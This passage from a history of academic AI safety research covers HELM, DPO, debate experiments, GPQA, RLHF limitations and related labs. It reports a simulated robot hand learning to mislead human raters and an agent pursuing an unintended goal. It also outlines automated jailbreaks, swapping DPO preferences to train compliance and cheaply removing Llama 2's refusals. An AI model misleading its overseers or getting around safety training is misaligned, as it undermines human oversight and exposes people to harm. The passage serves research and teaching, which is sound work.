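Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an Anthropic model had no tests in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and gave every model the same style of prompt. The consistent style mattered because a prompt's wording and examples could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. The evaluation required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the rest. That is a lot for a university, but far less than training such models would cost.

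OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's model was in the top three on all of these, although a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had ten times as many parameters. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were the only large ones trained to follow instructions, so Liang and colleagues concluded that this training probably had broad benefits. They could not rule out other explanations, because the companies said little about how they had built the models.

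Other results showed weaknesses that a single accuracy score can hide. The Microsoft and Nvidia model answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, but only 38.9% when the researchers altered the text with changes such as typing errors. Meta's OPT was the best model at predicting tweets in African American English, but still needed about 40% more bits per character for them than for tweets in White English. Liang and colleagues also warned that some models' training data might have included the test questions, and that they had only limited evidence about how common this was.

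HELM kept growing for several years. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) found four multilingual open-weight models among the ten best at Arabic tasks, whereas in 2022 the open models consistently trailed the closed ones. But according to CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers will maintain it when they can, and the code and old results will stay online, but the centre will add no new features or evaluations. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw old models.

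Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark", which needs engineers for as long as companies release new models. Providing them is difficult for a university group because students leave and grants end. According to a grant record reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for an additional HELM engineer. Open Philanthropy also gave $2,937,000 for a more specialised benchmark, led by Liang, of how well AI agents carry out cybersecurity tasks. That is more than twice the grant that had paid for Liang and three students for four years.

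### Direct preference optimisation

The Stanford method most widely used to train language models came from elsewhere in the university. RLHF, which researchers at AI companies did much to develop, usually has three stages. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage is complicated and often unstable, and the model has to keep generating new answers.

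*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train language models directly on people's choices. Its first three authors, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, were doctoral students. The others, Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn, were Stanford professors. Finn had also worked on WILDS.

The method, known as DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. The developers want a model π that maximises

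E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is normally the model as it was before this stage. The KL term measures how far π has drifted from π_ref by averaging log(π/π_ref) over π's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or give nearly the same answer every time.

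Mathematicians already knew the form of the best possible model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) then makes the results add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

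r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the standard model of human choice, the probability that someone prefers answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The formula then contains only the probabilities that the two language models give to the answers, so there is no need for a separate reward model. Developers can train π to minimise this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

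−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. Compared with the reference model, π is then about 7.4 times as likely to give the preferred answer and 0.37 times as likely to give the other. The loss is

−log σ(0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1)) = −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554.

The model has improved since training began, when both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693. But σ(0.3) is only 0.574, which implies a 57% chance that people prefer the better answer, so training will keep widening the gap between the log-ratios. It widens the gap less strongly as this probability rises. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this adjustment, it could make the model's writing incoherent.

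They tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. For the same amount of drift from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO could use the true reward.

In the second task, summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which the models had not trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

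The comparison was weaker on the third task, answering people's questions, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than a model without PPO training. They instead compared DPO with generating 128 answers and picking the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well with far less computation.

These experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters and did not test whether DPO would work as well on much larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues also noticed a slight decline in performance late in one training run and wondered whether the model was exploiting errors in its implied reward, as models do in ordinary RLHF. Some of the same researchers later found that DPO does have this problem.

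Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −7 for the preferred answer and −10 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1, although in the first case the model has become about 1,100 times less likely to give the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this can undo safety training. They used DPO to teach a version of Meta's Llama 3 to prefer some refusals of harmful requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO on every task they tried, including competitive programming.

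Developers used DPO anyway, probably because it is much simpler. Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024. By 2025, textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covered it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviewed its many variants. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used it in late 2025 to train its open Olmo 3 models, followed by reinforcement learning. The largest companies publish too little about how they trained their 2026 models for outsiders to know how much they still rely on DPO.

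### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety grew out of engineering. An early description by the centre lists four professors and their research groups. The professors included Clark Barrett and David Dill, who worked on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement), and Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer.

Barrett's doctoral thesis introduced an approach to solving logical constraints now known as satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, according to Stanford HAI. Engineers use it to look for errors in hardware and software. In 2017 Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and two colleagues adapted it to neural networks in a program called Reluplex. An SMT solver can check whether any harmful change exists within distance ε of an image, and its answer is correct whenever it finishes. But an exact solver can take hours on one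 image, even for a network with about 100 hidden units. Raghunathan's certificates can fail to certify a safe image, but Liang's students accepted some false alarms of this kind so that they could certify larger networks.

Kochenderfer takes aviation as his model. In a profile by Stanford University (2025), he describes how flying became very safe through decades of small improvements, testing and some risk-taking. The comparison suits systems such as collision avoidance, for which engineers can write down what the aircraft must never do. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer. The aviation approach also depends on learning from accidents, which would help little if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

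By 2026 the centre had grown to more than 16 affiliated faculty and more than 30 graduate students, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Barrett and Kochenderfer led it with Grace Gao, who works on navigation and the safety of autonomous systems. Verification was still central, and the theme of the annual meeting on October 5, 2026, was "Trust, Verified". But the centre also invited speakers from leading AI companies (Stanford Center for AI Safety, 2026), and some of its members have worked on topics closer to the Berkeley groups'. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $153,820 for research on AI alignment by Barrett and a student, Scott Viteri.

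### Who set out to work on safety

Steinhardt was clearly concerned with AI safety, as his 2015 essay shows, and his thesis, *Learning from Untrusted Data*, dealt with a security problem. Raghunathan, one of the first Open Phil AI fellows, shared this concern and now runs her own research group at Carnegie Mellon. Liang is harder to classify, since he took safety funding and trained safety researchers but at first spent only about a fifth of his research time on the subject. Koh and Sagawa worked on a problem from the safety agenda, but they presented their work as making machine learning reliable in hospitals, fields and cities.

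The DPO researchers are the best example of people whose methods safety teams adopted. They mentioned safety as one reason to control what models say, but most of their paper is about making training simpler and more effective. They thanked Stanford programmes and the US Navy's research office for funding, and named no AI safety funder. Under the rule this history uses, they don't count as trained by a safety group, though their method has probably changed more language models than any certificate or benchmark from Liang's students.

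DPO also works with any set of preferences. A company can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can swap the preferred and rejected answers and use DPO to train the model to comply.

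## Groups at Carnegie Mellon, New York University, MIT and beyond

Safety research spread partly because several members of the first groups became professors elsewhere and took on students of their own. Raghunathan moved from Stanford to Carnegie Mellon. Jaime Fernández Fisac left the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) for Princeton in the summer of 2020, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell left it for MIT in July 2021, according to CHAI. Karthika Mohan, a postdoc at the centre, went to Oregon State University, as CHAI announced in 2021. Pang Wei Koh, who had co-led WILDS in Liang's group, went to the University of Washington.

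By 2026, some of the new professors' students had become professors too. Stephen Casper earned his doctorate under Hadfield-Menell and is now an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

Other groups formed when established professors moved into safety from other fields. Samuel Bowman at New York University had studied how neural networks process language, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon had studied optimisation and machine learning. Professors like these could make the move quickly because they already had students, grants and a reputation.

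### Carnegie Mellon: robustness

Kolter works on robustness with Raghunathan and with Matt Fredrikson, a computer-security researcher. He and Fredrikson co-founded the company Gray Swan, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, so he has ties to the industry whose products he tests.

Kolter's group worked on certified defences at the same time as Liang's. Kolter and his doctoral student Eric Wong developed a certificate based on linear programming, an approach that Raghunathan later improved on at Stanford. None of these methods worked well on large networks. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter published a method called randomised smoothing, which avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

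The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of size σ to each, and lets the network classify all of them. The most common answer wins. An attacker who alters the original image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, which can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning answer gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no attack smaller than

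R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against any attack smaller than 0.5. Earlier certificates had mostly covered small pictures such as handwritten digits. But an attack's size here is the total change to the image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and a typical ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 numbers. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each by only about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Each guarantee is also statistical and required running the network about 100,000 times.

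Raghunathan and Kolter also worked on distributional shift with the students Christina Baek and Yiding Jiang. Measuring a model's accuracy in new conditions normally requires correct answers from those conditions, which may not exist yet. In 2022 they found a partial solution based on how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without correct answers. When models' accuracy in the new conditions has a straight-line relationship with their accuracy in the old ones, agreement usually follows almost the same line, so researchers can use it to estimate accuracy. When agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy usually doesn't either, so researchers can tell when the estimate is likely to be unreliable.

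The group's best-known result came in July 2023, when Andy Zou, working with Kolter, Fredrikson and others, showed that a program could find inputs that made safety-trained chatbots, including some companies' closed models, comply with harmful requests. Zou was a doctoral student of Kolter and Fredrikson and had worked on MMLU at Berkeley.

Until then, people had mostly found such inputs by hand, and a company could block each one as it became known. That approach does not work against a program that can keep producing more. The result also gave researchers a repeatable test for defences, much as standard attacks on images had years earlier.

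Simple filters stopped the first version of the attack, but later versions got past them. Wong, by then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, helped develop a defence that applies smoothing to text. It makes several randomly altered copies of a request, gives each to the model and follows the majority of the responses. This works against attacks that depend on exact wording, but a harmful request in plain words stays harmful after a few random changes.

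In 2024 Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and colleagues tried a different approach, called circuit breakers. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, and an attacker looks for a way to prevent the refusal. Circuit breakers instead change the internal activations a model has while it is producing something harmful. Let h₀ be the original model's activations for some text and h the new model's. The training adds up two penalties:

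- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h₀)), which is high when h still points in the same direction as h₀
- on ordinary text, ‖h − h₀‖, which is high when h has changed at all

The new model therefore becomes incoherent when it starts to produce harmful text, whatever the input, and otherwise behaves much as before. The defence did well against automated attacks it had not seen in training. But later in 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, had skilled people attack several defended models, including one with circuit breakers, in multi-turn conversations. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. The new automated tests were therefore useful for rejecting weak defences, but passing them did not mean a model could withstand a person who kept trying over several turns.

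### New York University: testing debate

The NYU Alignment Research Group, which Bowman started in 2022, describes its work as experiments with language models that address longer-term concerns about highly capable AI. When NYU (2026) announced a $25,000 gift from Microsoft in July, it named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's three leaders. But Bowman says he led the group from 2022 to 2024 and is on long-term leave at Anthropic, so He He and Mengye Ren probably run it now. The gift was half of what an Open Phil AI fellow received each year before tuition.

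Bowman has said he favours benchmarks, data collection and human feedback over designing new models. His doctoral students from before the group existed, such as Alex Warstadt and Jason Phang, mostly worked on language and on adapting models to new tasks. Ethan Perez, the Open Philanthropy fellow, also took his doctorate at NYU, but his advisers were Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela. Julian Michael, who joined the group after a doctorate at the University of Washington, and David Rein worked on its two best-known projects.

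The first project tested debate, a method of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a system trained to win these debates should learn to tell the truth.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with human debaters, because no AI could yet argue as well as a skilled person. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, one right and one wrong answer, and whatever the debaters wrote.

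In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of these could be quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions, had to state a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25, while one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. Saying 50% at the start and stopping scores −1.

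Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as a debater. The researchers repeated both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
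| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Some of the questions had flawed answers, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would be right about 92.5% of the time. Judges of human debates came fairly close to that accuracy. Human debate was also the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by reporting 50% confidence and stopping.

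Human advisers working alone fooled the judge 40% of the time when they lied. In 52% of the wrong judgments with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In debate, an opponent can quote that evidence. The most common problem in debate was that the honest debater failed to use good evidence, which happened in 46% of the wrong judgments. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. These error percentages come from only about 25 wrong judgments in each condition.

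Michael and colleagues argue that debate should work better as AI systems get better at arguing, while relying on a single adviser should work worse. When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% with a single adviser, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. When GPT-4 was the single adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one, perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were noticeably bad.

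The main comparison, 84% against 74%, is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The conditions were also not perfectly matched, because Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the single-adviser version in June, and the participants changed over those months. The experts' only advantage was that they had read the story, whereas a superhuman system would have a much larger advantage over a person. Students may also have missed the best dishonest strategies, which an AI trained on millions of debates might find.

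The test was also unusually hard on the baseline, a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which real AI systems don't do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added a version called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), other researchers have criticised using the original version as a benchmark. But the review also describes an experiment that supports the NYU group's worry, because judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

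Another limit of the NYU experiment was that the judges had no opinions about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had firm views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after advice from a single AI.

To use debate on a large scale, developers would need an AI to replace the human judge, and it is less clear whether one can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped weaker judges give better training rewards to stronger models. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people who started with a wrong belief corrected it and that weaker AI judges did not. The second paper's AI results were mixed, and some of its debaters were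 only slightly more capable than the judges, so debate may have had little to add.

### GPQA

Oversight experiments need questions that a judge can't answer alone. In November 2023, Rein, Michael, Bowman and colleagues released the NYU group's second project, GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), a set of science questions of this kind.

People who had or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the four-option multiple-choice questions. An expert in the same field answered each question and suggested improvements. The writer then revised it, and a second expert answered the new version. Finally, three non-experts, who were highly educated in other fields, tried it. They could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

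*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results as 65% accuracy for experts, or 74% after leaving out mistakes they recognised afterwards, and 34% for non-experts. Guessing would give 25%. The gap shows that experts can find answers that outsiders mostly can't look up. But since experts scored only 65%, some of the questions may have been wrong or unclear.

The full collection has 546 questions, the main set has 448, and a stricter set called Diamond has 198, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. For Diamond, Rein and colleagues kept questions that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Developers usually report scores on this set. Many sources, including Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, wrongly give 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on it. The experts must have scored higher than 65%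 on Diamond because of how its questions were chosen.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) praised GPQA's staying power but called it "clearly saturated", and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the company no longer runs the test on new models.

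The remaining errors may be due more to flawed questions than to weaknesses in the models. The experts who checked Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the official answers often enough that the project marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable. A model that got only those seven wrong would score 96.5%.

GPQA is still useful for oversight research with human judges, because its questions are as hard for non-experts with a web browser as they were in 2023. For *FindTheFlaws*, experts wrote subtly wrong solutions to GPQA Diamond questions so that researchers can test whether non-experts, or their AI assistants, notice the errors. GPQA works less well with AI judges, because recent models can probably answer the questions already.

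### MIT: the limits of human feedback

Hadfield-Menell, now an associate professor, runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. He led the work on assistance games and the off-switch game at Berkeley. He says the group studies learning from human feedback, the internals of AI models, and the social structures needed to oversee AI. He advised Stephen Casper (SCAI, *Stephen Casper*, 2025), whose doctorate the Future of Life Institute helped to fund.

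*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) is the group's most ambitious survey. By then, RLHF was the main way companies trained chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but little public work had gathered its weaknesses in one place. The survey had 32 authors, including people at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, NYU and ETH Zurich, and none listed an affiliation with a company that develops large language models.

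Casper and colleagues sorted the problems by the stage of RLHF where they arise. They called a problem tractable if better methods could fix it within RLHF, and fundamental if fixing it would require an approach that is no longer RLHF.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 | People can't judge very difficult work well |
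| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Training the AI system on the reward | 4 | 2 | The system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 | None listed |

Some of the tractable problems are serious. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping the object. A better camera view would fix this failure, but it would not fix the related fundamental problem that a system rewarded for people's approval benefits from misleading them whenever it can.

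Asking people only which of two answers they prefer causes another problem. Suppose they always judge action A to be worth 1. They judge action B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when they miss its benefits. B is worth 4 on average even by their own judgments, but they prefer A in 60% of comparisons. The standard formula for human choice, which DPO also uses, then gives A the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the training more likely to wrongly rank A above B.

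People also disagree with one another. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. RLHF usually treats these disagreements as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

They recommended using RLHF as one of several layers of protection that fail in different ways. They also wanted companies to tell auditors, and where possible the public, how they choose evaluators, how they handle disagreement and what their tests found. They were already considering studying RLHF through assistance games, in which the machine can choose to ask the human for feedback.

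The survey's distinction is useful but partly a matter of definition, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is not sharp. If developers give evaluators an AI assistant or a debate to watch, one could call the result improved RLHF or a different method, and that choice would determine which category the difficulty of judging hard tasks belongs in. Removing the separate reward model, as DPO does, leaves all the problems with the feedback itself. Developers now also train models on mathematics and code that a program can check, which avoids human judgment for those tasks but not for advice, essays or ethics.

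The Algorithmic Alignment Group's later work goes beyond RLHF and includes 2025 papers on the risks of open-weight models, on deepfake videos and on "open-universe" assistance games. Unlike the original games, these let the machine consider goals that nobody listed in advance.

### Cambridge, Montreal, Toronto and Northeastern

The RLHF survey had several authors at Cambridge, where David Krueger became an assistant professor in 2021. He had earned his doctorate at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and returned there in 2024 as a professor at the Université de Montréal. His Cambridge students included Usman Anwar, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Lauro Langosco, the former Berkeley intern.

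Langosco, Krueger and colleagues gave one of the clearest demonstrations that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level, so nobody could tell from the training scores whether the agent had learned to get the coin or just to reach the end. When they moved the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them for a goal its designers hadn't intended.

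At Toronto, Roger Grosse studies how training data shapes a model. With his student Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, where he also worked, he published a method in 2023 for estimating which training documents made a language model more likely to give a particular answer. The estimate for a document z is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ is the model's parameters, f measures how likely the answer is, L is the training loss, and H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is far too many to compute with directly, so they used an approximation. It worked on models with up to 52 billion parameters. For small models, the most influential documents often just shared words with the question, while for larger ones they more often shared its ideas, sometimes in another language. An academic group would have struggled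 to do this alone, because it requires both a large model and the data that trained it.

His colleague David Duvenaud was known for neural networks based on differential equations before he turned to safety, and he trained students such as Ricky Chen in that subject. He has also moved away from experiments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he, Krueger and four others argue that people could lose control of society without any sudden AI takeover. Governments and companies now serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent, and that dependence weakens as AI replaces people. The argument is plausible, but laboratory experiments can test only small parts of it.

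David Bau's group at Northeastern works on interpretability. In 2022, he, Kevin Meng and others studied where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the model's input so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Activations in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name, mattered most. By changing the weights of one such layer, they could make the model write as though the tower were in Rome. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the places this test identifies are not reliably the best places to edit, so being able to change a fact somewhere doesn't prove that the model stores it there.

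Bau's group has also trained postdocs, including Samuel Marks, who also co-wrote the RLHF survey. Bau leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF awarded $9 million in 2024. The project runs large open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and change the models' activations. This helps universities without enough hardware, but it can't give them access to closed models.

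### Newer groups in Europe and Asia

Maksym Andriushchenko started a group on AI safety and alignment in 2025 at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. He had earned his doctorate at EPFL in Switzerland and co-written the circuit-breaker paper. In 2024 he helped lead AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email and web search. Some leading models carried out many of the tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safety training, which suggests that training to refuse harmful requests in conversation had not fully carried over to agent tasks.

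In May 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute, which gave a university centre an official role in testing. In 2025 the institute led its counterparts from other countries in a joint test of language models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili.

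## The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022, the year Hendrycks finished his doctorate at Berkeley. Zhang had helped organise an early round of MATS, the research training programme outside the university. The centre does its own research, lends computing power to university groups and campaigns for AI regulation. It is a spin-off, but many of its papers have authors at Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon, so it's often hard to say which institution deserves the credit.

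### Money and staff

In its first year the centre had five employees, $6,660,060 in revenue and $816,760 in expenses, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. By 2023 it had more than a dozen employees, TIME reported.

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth. It granted the centre $5,160,000 in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*), which would be more than three quarters of that year's revenue if the centre booked it all at once. Another $4,025,729 followed in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). A separate $1,433,000 paid for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*). Open Philanthropy gave $1,866,559 more in October 2023, which its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes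 as enough for about a year of operations. The four grants total about $12.5 million.

The centre found other donors. In 2024 it had revenue of $10.2 million and a budget of $7.2 million, and no single funder gave half or more of the revenue, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a machine-written summary of its tax filing. Two of the main funders were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Both mostly pass on money from donors who can stay anonymous, so outsiders can't easily tell who gave it.

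Neither founder seems to have published a reason for choosing a nonprofit over a university post, but the centre's activities suggest one. A new assistant professor has to teach, apply for grants and wait several years for the first students to graduate. At a nonprofit, Hendrycks could hire researchers and engineers straight away and set up a sister organisation to lobby for particular bills, which a professor's laboratory could hardly do.

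### A computing cluster for university groups

Experiments on large language models need processors that few professors can afford. In February 2023 the centre began offering free use of a cluster of 256 A100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI. For comparison, Stanford's first HELM evaluation needed about 19,500 GPU hours, which the whole cluster could supply in a little over three days.

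According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*, a professor or other principal investigator must propose a project and can add up to four collaborators at first. A project's total computing time is unlimited, but a single job must normally finish within 48 hours, and jobs that need many processors wait longer. Access lasts for one or two four-month periods, timed to end just after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences, and the investigator must report on progress to keep it.

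The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* was primarily for professors and had closed by April 2025. By September 2025, outside researchers could apply to use the cluster only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, according to the centre's *Compute Cluster*.

The cluster supports about 20 laboratories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *About us*. The centre's yearly reviews count users instead of laboratories. About 200 users had produced 32 papers by November 2023 (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023)), and about 350 had produced 109 by the end of 2024 (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024)).

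Several of the groups in this history have used the cluster, including those of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Krueger, David Bau and Chelsea Finn. Andy Zou and his colleagues used it for their automated attack on chatbots. Another group found the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. A third removed most of Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests for a few hundred dollars. A fourth built a lie detector that works by asking a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looking for a pattern in the answers.

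In the centre's 2023 survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied thought their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster. The rest thought it had sped up their work significantly. The laboratories had little reason to call free computing unnecessary, but the number of papers makes their claim believable.

Unlike Open Philanthropy's fellowship, the cluster comes with rules about topics. The centre excludes work that improves general capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks's own agenda, for suitable topics. The centre seems to apply the rule fairly loosely. The papers it lists include one by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues on better numerical representations of text and another on testing agents that use websites, both of which look more like ordinary machine learning than safety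 research.

### Courses, fellowships and prizes

About 100 people took the centre's technical course on machine-learning safety in 2023, and 240 took a less technical one, based on Hendrycks's textbook, in 2024. A dozen philosophers spent seven months on its philosophy fellowship and wrote 21 papers, and the centre now runs a three-month fellowship on AI and society. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building* also lists SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, and $2,000 scholarships for undergraduate and master's students who find a research mentor. The scholarships are tiny compared with the cost of a doctorate, but one could help an undergraduate finish the paper that gets them into a doctoral programme.

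The Center for AI Safety may also have influenced government funding. In its 2023 review, it says it helped initiate and advise a $20 million National Science Foundation fund for AI safety, which is almost certainly Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If so, the programme's resemblance to *Unsolved Problems* probably wasn't a coincidence.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Long Phan and colleagues introduced representation engineering in October 2023. They started from a concept, such as honesty, and looked for a direction in the model's overall activity that corresponds to it. Interpretability researchers before them had often begun with small parts of a network, such as the attention heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit.

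To find the direction, they give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt might tell it to make statements as an honest person would, and the other as a dishonest person would. They record the activations for both, subtract one set from the other, and use principal component analysis to find v, the main direction of the differences.

If v has length 1, the activations h contain h·v of the concept. Suppose there are only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 2). The reading is then

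0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

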